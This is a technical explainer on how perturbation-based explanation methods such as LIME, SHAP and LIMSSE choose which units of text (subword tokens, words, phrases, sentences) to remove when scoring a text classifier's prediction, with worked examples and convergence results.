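# Words, Subwords, Phrases or Sentences: Choosing What to Remove When Explaining a Text Classifier

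## What is removed when a text classifier's prediction is explained

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) groups this task with recognising faces and grading homework, which also assign a category to an input. Most classifiers return a probability for every category, and the user takes the most probable category as the prediction. *LimeOut* (2020), a paper on fairness, gives the example of an Amazon review that praises a product as easy to set up and then complains about the instructions. The classifier returns 0.68 for positive and 0.32 for negative. Explaining that prediction means identifying which parts of the review produced the 0.68.

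Perturbation explanations remove part of the text, run the classifier again and record how much the probability changes. They don't require access to the classifier's internals, so they work on any classifier. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 removal-based methods for text and other data. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which tests whether something matters by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

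A table of patient data is already divided into columns, but a review is a string of characters, so someone has to decide which pieces to remove when explaining a prediction. An explanation's removable unit is the smallest piece of text that is removed or kept as a whole. It may be a word, part of a word, a phrase or a sentence.

How removing text can affect a prediction depends on the classifier's input. A bag-of-words model receives only word counts, sometimes weighted to give rare words more influence. Lecturers at Stanford describe its assumption as "position doesn't matter", so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are the same input. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, receives an ordered sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes those numbers using the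 surrounding tokens, so "good" has different numbers after "not" than it does alone.

The best-known transformer for classification is Google's BERT. Its vocabulary comes from WordPiece, an algorithm Google developed for the purpose, according to Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*. Developers usually train such a model first on a large body of unlabelled text, then add output layers and train it further on labelled examples (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Explainability for Large Language Models*). BERT also adds a token to the sequence, and the numbers for that token represent the whole sentence, so *PLEX* (2025) gives it a central role in classification.

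If a review contains "good" twice, a bag-of-words model must give the same output whichever one is deleted, but a transformer may give quite different outputs for the two deletions.

### From a text to a list of scores

The review "The film is not good. It is not worth spending good money on." can be cut into five phrases: "The film", "is not good", "It", "is not worth" and "spending good money on". A presence vector is then a list of five ones and zeros, with 1 for each phrase that stays and 0 for each that is removed. The original review is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) stands for "The film. It is not worth spending good money on." The vector doesn't record word order, so the program has to store the order separately to rebuild a text. *LIMEtree* (2020) makes this requirement explicit.

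The program draws many presence vectors and builds the altered text for each. It sends these texts to the classifier and records the probability of one chosen class for each text. The label alone would be of little use, because most small removals change the probability but not the label. For this reason, LIME, one of the most popular of these methods, needs a real-valued output even when the user only cares about the label (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*).

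Write D for the set of all d units, and u(S) for the classifier's output on the text that keeps only the units in S. The simplest score for unit i is the leave-one-out score, the drop in output when that unit alone goes:

a(i) = u(D) − u(D without i)

Removing one unit at a time requires one altered text per unit, and it misses units that duplicate each other. If a reviewer writes both "awful" and "terrible", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, removing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so both score zero.

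The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by looking at each unit in every possible company. Start from an empty text, add the units one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when unit i arrives. The average over all orders is

φ(i) = (1/d) × Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, |S| is the number of units in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The Shapley values of all units add up exactly to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on the empty one. The price is that an exact calculation needs all 2^d subsets, so in practice programs estimate it from a sample.

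LIME goes a third way and fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the classifier on the altered texts:

g(z) = b(0) + b(1)z(1) + … + b(d)z(d)

Here z is the presence vector, and the coefficient b(i) is the score of unit i. LIME gives altered texts more weight in the fit when they are close to the original. The surrogate learns from the classifier's outputs, not the true labels, as explained in the documentation of ELI5, a toolkit with a similar method. The same page recommends checking an explanation by deleting the highlighted words, which can be done by hand. In its example, a newsgroup post, the highlighted words include "kidney", "stones" and "medication". Without the highlighted words, the classifier ranks the religion category (0.414) ahead of medicine (0.376).

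A small invented example shows how the three summaries differ. The text is "not good", each word is a unit, and the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.5 for an empty text, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good". The leave-one-out scores are −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". The Shapley values are −0.45 and +0.05. An unweighted linear surrogate gives the same values as Shapley, but its formula is off by 0.175 on each of the four outputs. Some error is unavoidable because no sum of separate effects can reproduce an interaction, which is an effect that depends on several units being present together. Here, "good" raises the probability when it stands alone and lowers it after "not". Its score of +0.05 is a correct average of these two effects but does not describe either one. The size of the surrogate's errors is one simple measure of fidelity, which is how well an explanation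 matches what drives the output.

When "not good" is a single unit, every method gives it a score of −0.4. The surrogate reproduces both remaining outputs exactly, but the explanation no longer shows the interaction between the two words. This −0.4 is a direct score because it comes from removing the whole unit at once. A summed score adds up the scores of the pieces instead. The Shapley values also sum to −0.4, as they must when the two words are the entire text, but the leave-one-out scores sum to −1.1, even though a probability can't fall by more than 1. *More Than Words* (2021), which groups tokens into sentences, describes both approaches and notes that summing commonly relies on the assumption that the pieces act independently.

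### One review, five sets of units

The same thirteen words yield very different lists, depending on where the cuts fall.

| Unit | The sample review | Number of units (d) | Possible presence vectors (2^d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword token | The / film / is / not / good / . / It / is / not / worth / sp / ending / good / money / on / . | 16 | 65,536 |
| Word occurrence | The / film / is / not / good / It / is / not / worth / spending / good / money / on | 13 | 8,192 |
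| Word type | the / film / is (twice) / not (twice) / good (twice) / it / worth / spending / money / on | 10 | 1,024 |
| Phrase | The film / is not good / It / is not worth / spending good money on | 5 | 32 |
| Sentence | The film is not good. / It is not worth spending good money on. | 2 | 4 |

A word occurrence is a word at one position in the document. A word type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs, so removing the type "good" removes both of its occurrences. A subword token is an entry from a transformer's vocabulary and is often shorter than a word. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending" split into "sp" and "ending"; another tokenizer may keep the word whole, which would reduce the token count to 15. The full stops count as tokens but not as words. The phrases were chosen by hand,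 and someone else could reasonably divide the text differently, for instance by joining "worth" to "spending good money on".

### The unit and the removal operator

Once a unit is chosen, the program needs a removal operator to make it absent. The three common operators for text delete the unit, replace it with a mask symbol, or fill the gap with other words. Suppose the unit is the first "not" in the sample review. Deletion gives "The film is good", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking gives "The film is [blank] good", and the classifier's response then depends partly on what it learned about blanks in training. Filling in may give "The film is very good" or "The film is quite good", and the program can average the outputs over many such candidates. But if the rest of the review makes "not" the most likely word for the gap, the replacement will often be "not" again, and the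 program will have removed very little.

Sokol and Flach (2020) observe in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that a text classifier will usually accept a text with parts deleted, whereas most image classifiers cannot accept an image with a missing region, so something must fill the gap. With a transformer, however, deleting a token also shifts every later token to a new position and puts tokens next to each other that were not adjacent in the original text. According to a note in the code of ferret, a toolkit for explaining language models, masking and deleting give different results with transformers, and the toolkit lets the user choose between them.

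Covert and colleagues define an explanation method by three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to explain, and how to summarise the effects. All three presuppose a list of features, and for text we have to choose that list first.

Some software combines the two decisions. SHAP, a library for computing Shapley values, has separate settings for the tokenizer and the mask symbol, but LIME controls both decisions with a single switch. By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word. If the user asks for separate scores by position, LIME also replaces words with the placeholder UNKWORDZ instead of deleting them. If the scores then change, the user cannot tell whether the new unit or the new operator is responsible.

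The choice of unit and the choice of operator are separate, but a good operator sometimes needs a larger unit. Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer". Changing "Palm" alone gives a name that is not a city in Florida. They therefore treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with "Seattle", but the result, "Seattle, FL", is no better unless the state changes too. Their library allows this kind of grouping.

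### What the choice of unit fixes

Sokol and Flach write that the representation "defines the question that the explanation answers", and the sample review shows this. With word types, the score of "good" reflects what would happen if the reviewer had never used the word. With word occurrences, there are separate questions about the "good" that "not" reverses and the "good" in "good money", which has little to do with the film's quality. With phrases, the question is what the verdict "is not good" contributed. None of these is the correct question in general, and two explanations that use different units can disagree without either being wrong.

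The unit also sets the number of unknowns, and with it the number of classifier calls. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each call as a message that can carry only so many bits. Suppose that two units of the sample review decide the outcome. Among 16 subword tokens there are 120 possible pairs, and picking out the right one takes 6.9 bits; among 10 word types there are 45 pairs and 5.5 bits, and among 5 phrases 10 pairs and 3.3 bits. In general, to find the k units that matter out of d, the number of calls T must satisfy roughly

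T > (k/C) × log₂(d/k)

where C is the most that one call can deliver. An explanation that wants an accurate value for every unit needs calls in proportion to d itself. Below the limit no method of calculation helps. *The Query Channel* offers this as a reason for the instability of LIME across repeated runs, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still lists as a known defect of the method.

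The experiments behind the argument use simulated data and a photograph. With 300 calls, the match between the recovered and the true explanation fell rapidly as the number of image regions approached and passed 150 to 300. Karakaya and Ercetin extend the argument to text by analogy and leave the test to others, so their curves don't establish a threshold for tokenizers. Finer cutting almost certainly requires more calls.

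The choice of what to remove also affects how natural the altered texts are. A classifier trained on whole reviews or whole clinical notes is given texts unlike those it learned from, a difference called distribution shift. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) reports 500 altered versions of one text, which LIME made by masking random sets of tokens. Some kept only ten tokens and were close to nonsense. Zhao and colleagues add that a model can remain highly confident on nonsensical input, so the problem can't be detected from its output. Removing small units makes near-nonsense likely, though the number of units removed at once matters as much. Leave-one-out on single words produces texts close to the original. Removing a whole sentence leaves the others grammatical but can make them unclear. Without its first sentence, for example, the sample review opens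 with an "It" that refers to nothing.

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people interpret importance scores. Each of 50 crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences, with every word shaded by a random importance score, and rated how important one of the words had been to the model. Although the shading already showed the answer, the ratings also depended on irrelevant features such as word length, with short words rated lower. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length. The study did not compare words with larger units, so it does not show that people interpret scores for phrases or sentences any better.

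Using single words causes another problem in the clinical study. The 20 tokens that LIME selected most often included underscores, numbers and words like "no" and "and". Filtering these out makes a cleaner chart but can break up medical expressions that only have meaning as a whole. A larger unit keeps the expression intact but makes the explanation less precise. If "It is not worth spending good money on" gets a strongly negative score, the reader can't tell whether "not worth", "money" or the combination was responsible.

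## LIME's default: deleting every occurrence of a word

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. For text, the accompanying Python package removes word types by default, deleting every occurrence of a word together.

The package's documentation, reproduced on the site uithub, demonstrates the method on posts from two newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, sorts the posts with 92.4% accuracy. It gives one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME scores "Host" at 0.14 and "NNTP" at 0.12. Both words come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. Subtracting their scores gives a predicted probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 for the post without them, and the documentation reports a probability close to that. Because the forest receives only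 word counts, a reader needs only one score per word type.

### From one document to 5,000 altered texts

Mardaoui and Garreau formalized the procedure to prove results about it. For a document with d distinct words, LIME creates each altered text by drawing a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely, and then picking s of the distinct words at random. It deletes every occurrence of the words it picks, so a word that appears ten times counts as one deletion.

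Because s is uniform, altered texts are missing about half of their word types on average. The sample review from the previous section ("The film is not good. It is not worth spending good money on.") has ten types. About one in ten of its altered texts is missing a single type, and about one in ten is missing all of them, so the classifier receives only spaces and full stops.

By default, LIME uses 5,000 texts, starting with the unaltered original, and does not check for repeats. The sample review has only 1,024 possible presence vectors, so most of the 5,000 texts are repeats that the classifier has already scored. For a document with 50 word types, 5,000 texts cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

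LIME then weights each text by its distance from the original. It measures the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, between the text's presence vector and a vector of all ones. With s of d types deleted, the weight works out to

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

where ν, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight falls. The default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies distances by 100. For the sample review, a text that has lost one type gets a weight of 0.98, a text that has lost five gets 0.50, one that has lost nine gets 0.02, and an empty one 0.0003.

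The formula contains only s and d, so the weight does not depend on how much text is deleted. If LIME deletes "is", "not" and "good" from the sample review, six of the thirteen words disappear, leaving "The film. It worth spending money on." If it deletes "film", "worth" and "money", only three words disappear. Both deletions remove three of the ten types, so both texts get a weight of 0.81. The difference can be much larger in a long document, where deleting "the" may remove dozens of words but still counts as removing one type.

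The last step fits the linear surrogate model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(i) × [y(i) − g(z(i))]² + λ × Σ b(j)²

where y(i) is the classifier's output on altered text i, z(i) is that text's presence vector and g is the surrogate. The default λ is 1. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the first sum grows with the number of samples and the second with the number of word types, so with 5,000 samples and a few dozen types the penalty hardly matters.

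By default, LIME shows the user only ten words. It first fits the surrogate on all the words, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients, and then fits the surrogate again on those ten alone. (If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds words one at a time instead.) The second fit can change the scores somewhat, because the remaining words take over part of the effect of the dropped words. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection step out of their analysis.

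### Where a word begins and ends

To find the words to delete, LIME's package by default splits the text at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores. It treats two strings as the same type only if they match exactly. The code does not lowercase the text, so "Good" at the start of one sentence and "good" in the middle of another are separate units.

The blog post *LIME with code* runs the package step by step on a newsgroup post with 51 word types and prints the altered texts. In one of them, LIME has deleted "I", "Reply", "To" and "Adelaide". It has removed all three occurrences of "I", including two in the title "Why I am not Bertrand Russell", which appears twice in the newsgroup post. It has also removed "Adelaide" from the university's name but left the lowercase "adelaide" in the writer's email address, so the word is still present if the classifier ignores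 capitals.

By default, LIME also splits contractions at the apostrophe, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". In a review with "isn't", "don't" and "can't", it treats the three "t"s as one word and deletes them together, which damages all three negations. A user who wants different units can pass in another splitting rule or a function that returns a list of tokens.

### The presence vector has no word order, but the altered text does

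The setting that controls this is named "bow", for bag of words. The name can mislead, because although the presence vector is a bag of words, LIME sends the classifier an ordinary string. The code builds this string by skipping the deleted words and joining everything else in its original order, including spaces and punctuation. For example, deleting "plot" from "good plot, not good acting" gives "good , not good acting", so a classifier that reads word order still finds "not" directly before the second "good".

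The default limits what the surrogate can represent, though an order-sensitive classifier can still use word order. The two occurrences of "good" may affect the classifier's output in opposite ways, but the surrogate has only one coefficient for both.

The altered texts can be very sparse. The emptiest one in *LIME with code* keeps only the punctuation and two of the 51 types, "eleceng" and "me". The blog's random forest gives that text a probability of 0.90 for Christianity, compared with 0.72 for the full post. Its default weight is only 0.006, so it has little effect on the fit. Texts that have lost about 30 types have weights of around 0.3 and affect the fit considerably more.

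### What the scores converge to

If LIME draws enough altered texts, its scores settle on fixed values, which depend on the classifier, the document and the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau derive an exact expression for them. It becomes readable when the bandwidth is very large, so that all altered texts have nearly equal weight. Write ū(j) for the classifier's average output over the altered texts that keep word type j. For documents with many types the score is then approximately

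b(j) ≈ 3 × [ ū(j) − (1/d) × Σ ū(k) ]

where the sum runs over all d word types. The factor of 3 comes from the version in Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. A word scores high if the classifier's output is higher when that word has survived than when a typical word has survived. Unlike the leave-one-out score, LIME's score averages over texts that have, on the whole, lost half their vocabulary.

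The formula is easiest to check on a classifier whose workings are known, such as one that returns 1 if "food" is present and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1 among the altered texts that keep "food". Among those that keep some other given word, it is about 2/3, because about two thirds of them also keep "food". This share is above one half because texts that keep a given word tend to have lost few words. The score of "food" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the score of every other word is 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge to exactly these values, whatever the bandwidth.

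If the classifier returns 1 only when p given words are all present, then in the large-bandwidth limit LIME gives each of them a score of 6/((p+1)(p+2)), which is 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three. All other words get scores close to zero. The Shapley values of the p words would be 1/p, or 0.5 and 0.33, so the two methods nearly agree for short combinations and differ proportionally more for longer ones.

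The explanation of the sum of two classifiers is also the sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau use this to calculate the scores for a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In the large-bandwidth limit, the scores are about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 each for "about" and "everything". This ranking is sensible because "food" is sufficient alone, while the other two words must appear together. They ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a Yelp review containing 35 distinct words, and the results matched the theoretical values for the default bandwidth.

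Linear classifiers on TF-IDF values are the other case they solve. The TF-IDF value of a word is its count in the document times a factor that is larger for words that few other documents contain. LIME's analysis uses a normalised version, in which the squares of all the values in a document add up to 1. If the classifier multiplies each word's value by a model weight and adds up the products, the scores are approximately

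b(j) ≈ 1.36 × (model weight of word j) × (TF-IDF value of word j in the document)

The factor of 1.36 comes from the normalisation. When LIME deletes other words, the values of the remaining words rise so that their squares still add up to 1. Averaged over the altered texts that keep a given word, its value is about 1.22 times the original, or about 1.15 times if a second given word is also kept. This gives a factor of 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. The factor is the same for all words, so it doesn't change their ranking, but reading a score as a word's exact contribution to the full document overestimates that contribution by about a third. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and no dominant word in the document, but it agreed well with 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a document with 29 distinct words.

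In this formula, a word's count is part of its TF-IDF value, so a second occurrence roughly doubles the word's score. Splitting that score between the two occurrences would add no information, because the classifier's input doesn't distinguish them.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. A user who sees only the result at the default can't tell that the sign depends on the bandwidth.

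### How many samples are enough

The convergence theorem comes with a number of samples that guarantees it. Suppose the classifier's output is a probability. To be within a distance ε of the limiting scores, except with probability η, it is enough to have roughly

n ≥ d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

up to a constant. The ninth power grows very fast: a document with twice as many word types needs 512 times as many samples. The bandwidth term is even worse. At the default ν of 0.25 it equals e^160, or about 3 × 10^69. For the Yelp review with 35 types the first two factors alone come to more than 10^83, and LIME uses 5,000.

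This bound guarantees convergence above the stated number of samples, but LIME may also converge with fewer. The limit in *The Query Channel*, described earlier, is the number of calls below which no method can recover the explanation. The number LIME needs lies between the two. For short reviews, the experiments suggest that it is very far below d⁹, since 5,000 samples reproduced the predicted scores for documents of 29 and 35 types. The ninth power most likely comes from the method of proof. Solving the regression requires inverting a matrix with d + 1 rows, which can magnify sampling errors, and a proof must allow for the worst magnification.

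d⁹ is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many samples LIME needs. Good results on short reviews also don't guarantee good results on documents with several hundred word types, where sampling becomes a separate problem.

### An attention model

Decision trees on word presence and linear models on TF-IDF both ignore word order, so they are the most favourable cases for word types. Lopardo and colleagues study a classifier closer to a transformer, with a single attention layer. The layer gives each position in the text a weight, called its attention, and the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the tokens' contributions, each of which depends on the token and its position.

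For a model with one attention head, meaning one such set of weights, they find that LIME's score for word j is approximately

b(j) ≈ (3/2) × Σ [ α(t) × c(t) − α₀(t) × c₀(t) ]

where the sum runs over the positions t at which word j stands. Here α(t) is the attention at position t and c(t) the contribution of the token there, and α₀(t) and c₀(t) are the same quantities for a text made up entirely of placeholders. With several heads, the formula averages over them. LIME's score thus takes account of what the model does with a token after attending to it, which attention weights alone do not show. A token with high attention and a contribution of zero gets no credit, except for the difference that the placeholder makes.

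The placeholder is in the formula because Lopardo and colleagues define removal as replacing a word with an unknown-word token, which the Python package does not do by default. The substitution keeps every later word at its original position, which makes the mathematics manageable, but it also makes the scores depend on the placeholder. If the model treats the placeholder much as it treats the word, the score will be near zero however much the word matters.

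The theorem also assumes that no word occurs twice. Lopardo and colleagues expect it to hold approximately as long as no word makes up a large share of the text, and they acknowledge that it must fail in extreme cases, such as a text of two words repeated over and over. They report a good match on a review with 99 tokens and 71 word types. Over their whole test set, the average distance between LIME's scores and the formula was 0.808 (standard deviation 0.219), which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were.

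If the formula holds for repeated words, a word type's score is the sum of its occurrences' contributions. This does not extend to transformers in general.

In a single layer of this kind, a token's contribution doesn't depend on its neighbours, and the tokens share only the total attention, so "not" can't reverse the meaning of the "good" that follows it. In deeper transformers it can, and one occurrence of a word may then raise the classifier's score while another lowers it.

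### "good plot, not good acting"

A five-word text is enough to show what happens then. Suppose a classifier scores "good plot, not good acting" as

u = g1 + g2 − 2 × g2 × n

where g1 and g2 are 1 if the first and second "good" are present, and n is 1 if "not" is present. Each "good" adds one point, but "not" turns the second one from +1 into −1. The full text scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, a balanced review.

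Deleting the first "good" lowers the score to −1, so its leave-one-out score is +1. Deleting the second "good" raises the score to 1, so it gets −1. Deleting "not" leaves "good plot, good acting", which scores 2, so "not" gets −2. Deleting both occurrences of "good" leaves the output at 0, so the word type "good" gets a leave-one-out score of 0 and appears to be irrelevant, even though the whole review depends on it.

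LIME's default returns a nonzero score here because it doesn't compare only with the full text. The table shows the leave-one-out scores next to the values LIME's regression would converge to with its default weights, many samples, and no penalty.

| Removable unit | Leave-one-out score | LIME's regression |
|---|---|---|
| **Word occurrences** | | |
| first "good" | +1 | +1.09 |
| second "good" | −1 | −0.31 |
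| "not" | −2 | −1.31 |
| "plot", "acting" (each) | 0 | +0.09 |
| **Word types** | | |
| "good" (both) | 0 | +0.72 |
| "not" | −2 | −1.28 |
| "plot", "acting" (each) | 0 | +0.16 |

The type "good" gets +0.72 because many of the altered texts have lost "not". Together, the two occurrences add 2 to the score in those texts and nothing in the texts that keep "not", and +0.72 is an average of the two cases. It is a fair summary of the altered texts, but it doesn't show that the second "good" lowers the score of the actual review.

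The small positive scores for "plot" and "acting" are errors, since the classifier ignores both words. The surrogate misses the interaction between "not" and "good" and spreads part of the resulting error over the other words. These stray scores shrink in longer documents. The surrogate also predicts a score of 0.46 for the full text with word types and 0.37 with word occurrences, when the true score is 0. LIME's package returns this prediction with the explanation, so a user can compare it with the classifier's output.

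LIME's display makes the ambiguity harder to notice. When it highlights the document, it colours every occurrence of a word according to the word's single score. Both occurrences of "good" would appear in the same positive colour, as if LIME had scored each one separately. The package can also list a word with its positions, as in "bad_3-6-12", which shows that one score covers three places.

### The case for removing every copy

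Scoring each occurrence separately can fail just as badly. If a classifier only checks whether "good" is present, and a review contains it twice, deleting either occurrence leaves the other in place and the output does not change. Both leave-one-out scores are zero, although the prediction depends entirely on this word. Deleting both occurrences together gives the correct score of 1. The same failure occurred with "awful" and "terrible" earlier, but here the duplicates are easy to recognise because they are the same word.

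LIME's random deletions reduce the problem, since some altered texts lose both copies. In a long document with a large bandwidth, each of the two occurrences would get about 0.5, so the scores still add up to 1. With more copies, the total is lower. If "good" occurs ten times, the large-bandwidth formula gives each occurrence about 0.045, for a total of only 0.45. Scores that small could easily be left out of a list of the top ten words, and the reader would not learn that the classifier depends on "good".

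In the review of acting and plot, the opposite error occurs. The scores of the individual occurrences are informative, and adding them up hides the conflict. Copies that duplicate each other need to be removed together, while copies that play different roles in their sentences need separate scores. Nobody can tell from the text alone which situation applies, because it depends on the classifier.

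For classifiers that use only word counts or word presence, the default is the better choice. Scoring each occurrence separately would require estimating more scores, and those for the same word would differ only through sampling noise. The LIME documentation advises users to switch to scoring positions separately only if the classifier uses word order. Transformers have access to word order, though this doesn't show how much they rely on it.

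Users who keep the default can also check its results with a few extra classifier calls, by taking each high-scoring word that occurs more than once and deleting its occurrences one at a time. For "good plot, not good acting", this takes two extra calls, and the results, +1 and −1, show that the two occurrences of "good" have opposite effects. If no single deletion has an effect but the joint deletion does, the occurrences are redundant and the type score is the one to trust.

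### What changes when the user asks for positions

A user who wants a separate score for each occurrence of a word turns "bow" off. According to LIME's source code, this setting also changes how LIME removes a word, replacing it with the placeholder UNKWORDZ instead of deleting it.

Deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder can have quite different effects on a classifier that uses word order. If LIME deletes "very" from "not very good", the result is "not good", a common phrase that the reviewer didn't write. With the placeholder, the result is "not UNKWORDZ good", which keeps the two words apart but introduces a string that almost certainly wasn't in the classifier's training data. A bag-of-words classifier usually ignores strings outside its vocabulary, so the placeholder has the same effect as deletion. The choice therefore matters most for classifiers that use word order, and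 LIME's documentation recommends the placeholder for them.

The code does let users change the unit without changing the operator. If they set the placeholder to an empty string, LIME deletes single occurrences.

| | Deletion | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| **Word types** | the default | no setting for this |
| **Word occurrences** | "bow" off, empty placeholder | "bow" off |

Comparing the two entries in the deletion column tests the effect of changing the unit, and comparing the two in the bottom row tests the effect of changing the operator. The first comparison does not fully isolate the unit, because a document has more occurrences than types, and the number of units affects both the sampling and the weights. Lopardo and colleagues analyse the combination in the empty cell, word types with a placeholder, so their theorem describes neither of the package's two standard modes.

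Other implementations of LIME make different choices. ELI5 has an option for treating each token separately, which is off by default. The R version has a setting called "keep_word_position", also off by default; according to the help text in *R/character.R*, turning it on replaces each word with the word plus its position. The R version also uses a different rule to find words, which normally keeps "isn't" whole. The toolkit DIANNA reverses the default. Its *Source code for lime_text* calls the original Python package with "bow" off and takes its units from a tokenizer that the user must supply. ferret keeps UNKWORDZ only as an internal marker and, in its masking mode, replaces it with the transformer's mask token.

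Two papers that both report "LIME explanations" may therefore have removed different parts of the text in different ways. To make their results comparable, authors would have to state how they split the text, whether they remove all occurrences of a repeated word together, and what replaces a removed word.

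## Runs of adjacent words for models that read word order

LIME's default tends to leave scattered words behind. From the sample review it may keep only "film", "not" and "money", and the classifier then receives "film not. not money." This makes no difference to a bag-of-words model, but a model that reads word order scores combinations the reviewer never wrote. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) proposed keeping short runs of adjacent words instead. They named the method LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations).

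They built it for recurrent and convolutional networks, which were standard for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a memory after each one. The two common designs are the GRU and the LSTM. A convolutional network slides a narrow window, five words wide in these experiments, along the text and keeps the strongest response to each learned pattern.

### Short substrings and a linear model

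LIMSSE draws a length between one and six words, each equally likely, and then a starting position. It sends only that substring to the classifier, and repeats this process 3,000 times. From "The film is not good. It is not worth spending good money on." it may draw "not good" or "is not worth". The presence vector has one entry per word occurrence, so the two occurrences of "good" get separate scores. The ones in the vector are always adjacent, so "not good" reaches the classifier as written.

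Allowing only runs leaves few possible altered texts. A text of T words (six or more) has 6T − 15 substrings of one to six words. The sample review, with thirteen word occurrences, has 63 such substrings, compared with 8,192 presence vectors. A review of 100 words has 585 substrings, so 3,000 draws repeat most of them several times, and a program could just as well score each substring once.

The surrogate model adds up one score per position and has no constant term:

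g(z) = v(1)z(1) + … + v(T)z(T)

Poerner and colleagues fit it with three different loss functions, depending on what the classifier returns. If it returns only a label, they use logistic regression. Let y(i) be 1 when the classifier gives substring i the class under explanation and 0 otherwise, and let σ be the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The scores then minimise

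−Σ [ y(i) × log σ(g(z(i))) + (1 − y(i)) × log(1 − σ(g(z(i)))) ]

If the classifier returns a probability p(i), they minimise the squared error Σ [g(z(i)) − p(i)]². The remaining version replaces p(i) with the raw class score s(i), which a network computes before converting its outputs to probabilities.

None of the three gives more weight to substrings that are closer to the full text. A six-word piece of a 100-word review omits 94% of the words, and LIME's default formula would give it a weight of about 0.01. LIMSSE's scores therefore describe how words affect the classifier's output in very short contexts, not what would happen if a word were removed from the full review. The classifier also has to score fragments much shorter than any of its training texts.

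Keeping runs intact does not solve the problem with interactions either. For the previous section's invented classifier and its text "good plot, not good acting", the raw-score version converges to +0.97 for the first "good", −0.64 for "not" and −0.13 for the second "good" (with run lengths from one to five, since the text has only five words). The second "good" adds a point in "good" and "good acting" but subtracts one in "not good", and its score averages over these effects. LIME with separate positions gave it −0.31. Both scores have the right sign but are smaller in magnitude than the −1 found by deleting only that word.

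### Removing a window of N words

The main rival does the reverse, removing a run and keeping everything else. To score the word at position t, the program removes in turn each window of N adjacent words that contains it, and averages the drops in the class score:

φ(t) = (1/N) × Σ [ s(full text) − s(text without window w) ]

The sum runs over the N windows w that contain position t. For N = 1, this is the leave-one-out score. For N = 3, the score of the first "not" in the sample review averages the effects of removing "film is not", "is not good" and "not good. It". The method needs about one classifier call per word of the text, far fewer than LIMSSE's 3,000 for an ordinary review.

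Poerner and colleagues remove a window of words in two ways. Omission deletes the window and closes the gap. Occlusion replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network, with zeros, so later words keep their positions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still includes occlusion of single tokens or spans of tokens among its baselines.

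### Reviews stitched together from ten sentences

Comparing explanations requires cases where the right answer is known. Poerner and colleagues made such cases without human annotators. They trained five networks to sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative, with 95% to 96% accuracy. Then they split the test reviews into sentences, shuffled them, and joined them ten at a time into about 7,500 new documents. If a network classifies one of these documents as positive, the evidence should lie in sentences from positive reviews. An explanation counts as a hit when its top-ranked word comes from one of those sentences.

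Depending on the network, LIMSSE's hit rate was 0.91 to 0.94 with raw scores, 0.85 to 0.94 with probabilities, and 0.78 to 0.84 with labels alone, so the size of the output carries useful information. Window width mattered a good deal for omission. On the GRU, widening the window from one word to seven raised the hit rate from 0.79 to 0.92, which cut the misses by about 60%.

These figures are less impressive than they look because a randomly chosen word already scores 0.66 to 0.70. There are only two classes, and most of a document's sentences presumably come from the class that the network predicts. A second version of the test, which uses newsgroup posts on twenty topics, is harder to pass by chance. Random choice scores about 0.2 there, while LIMSSE using raw scores reaches 0.83 to 0.89. On the LSTM, omission rises from 0.54 with one word to 0.77 with seven.

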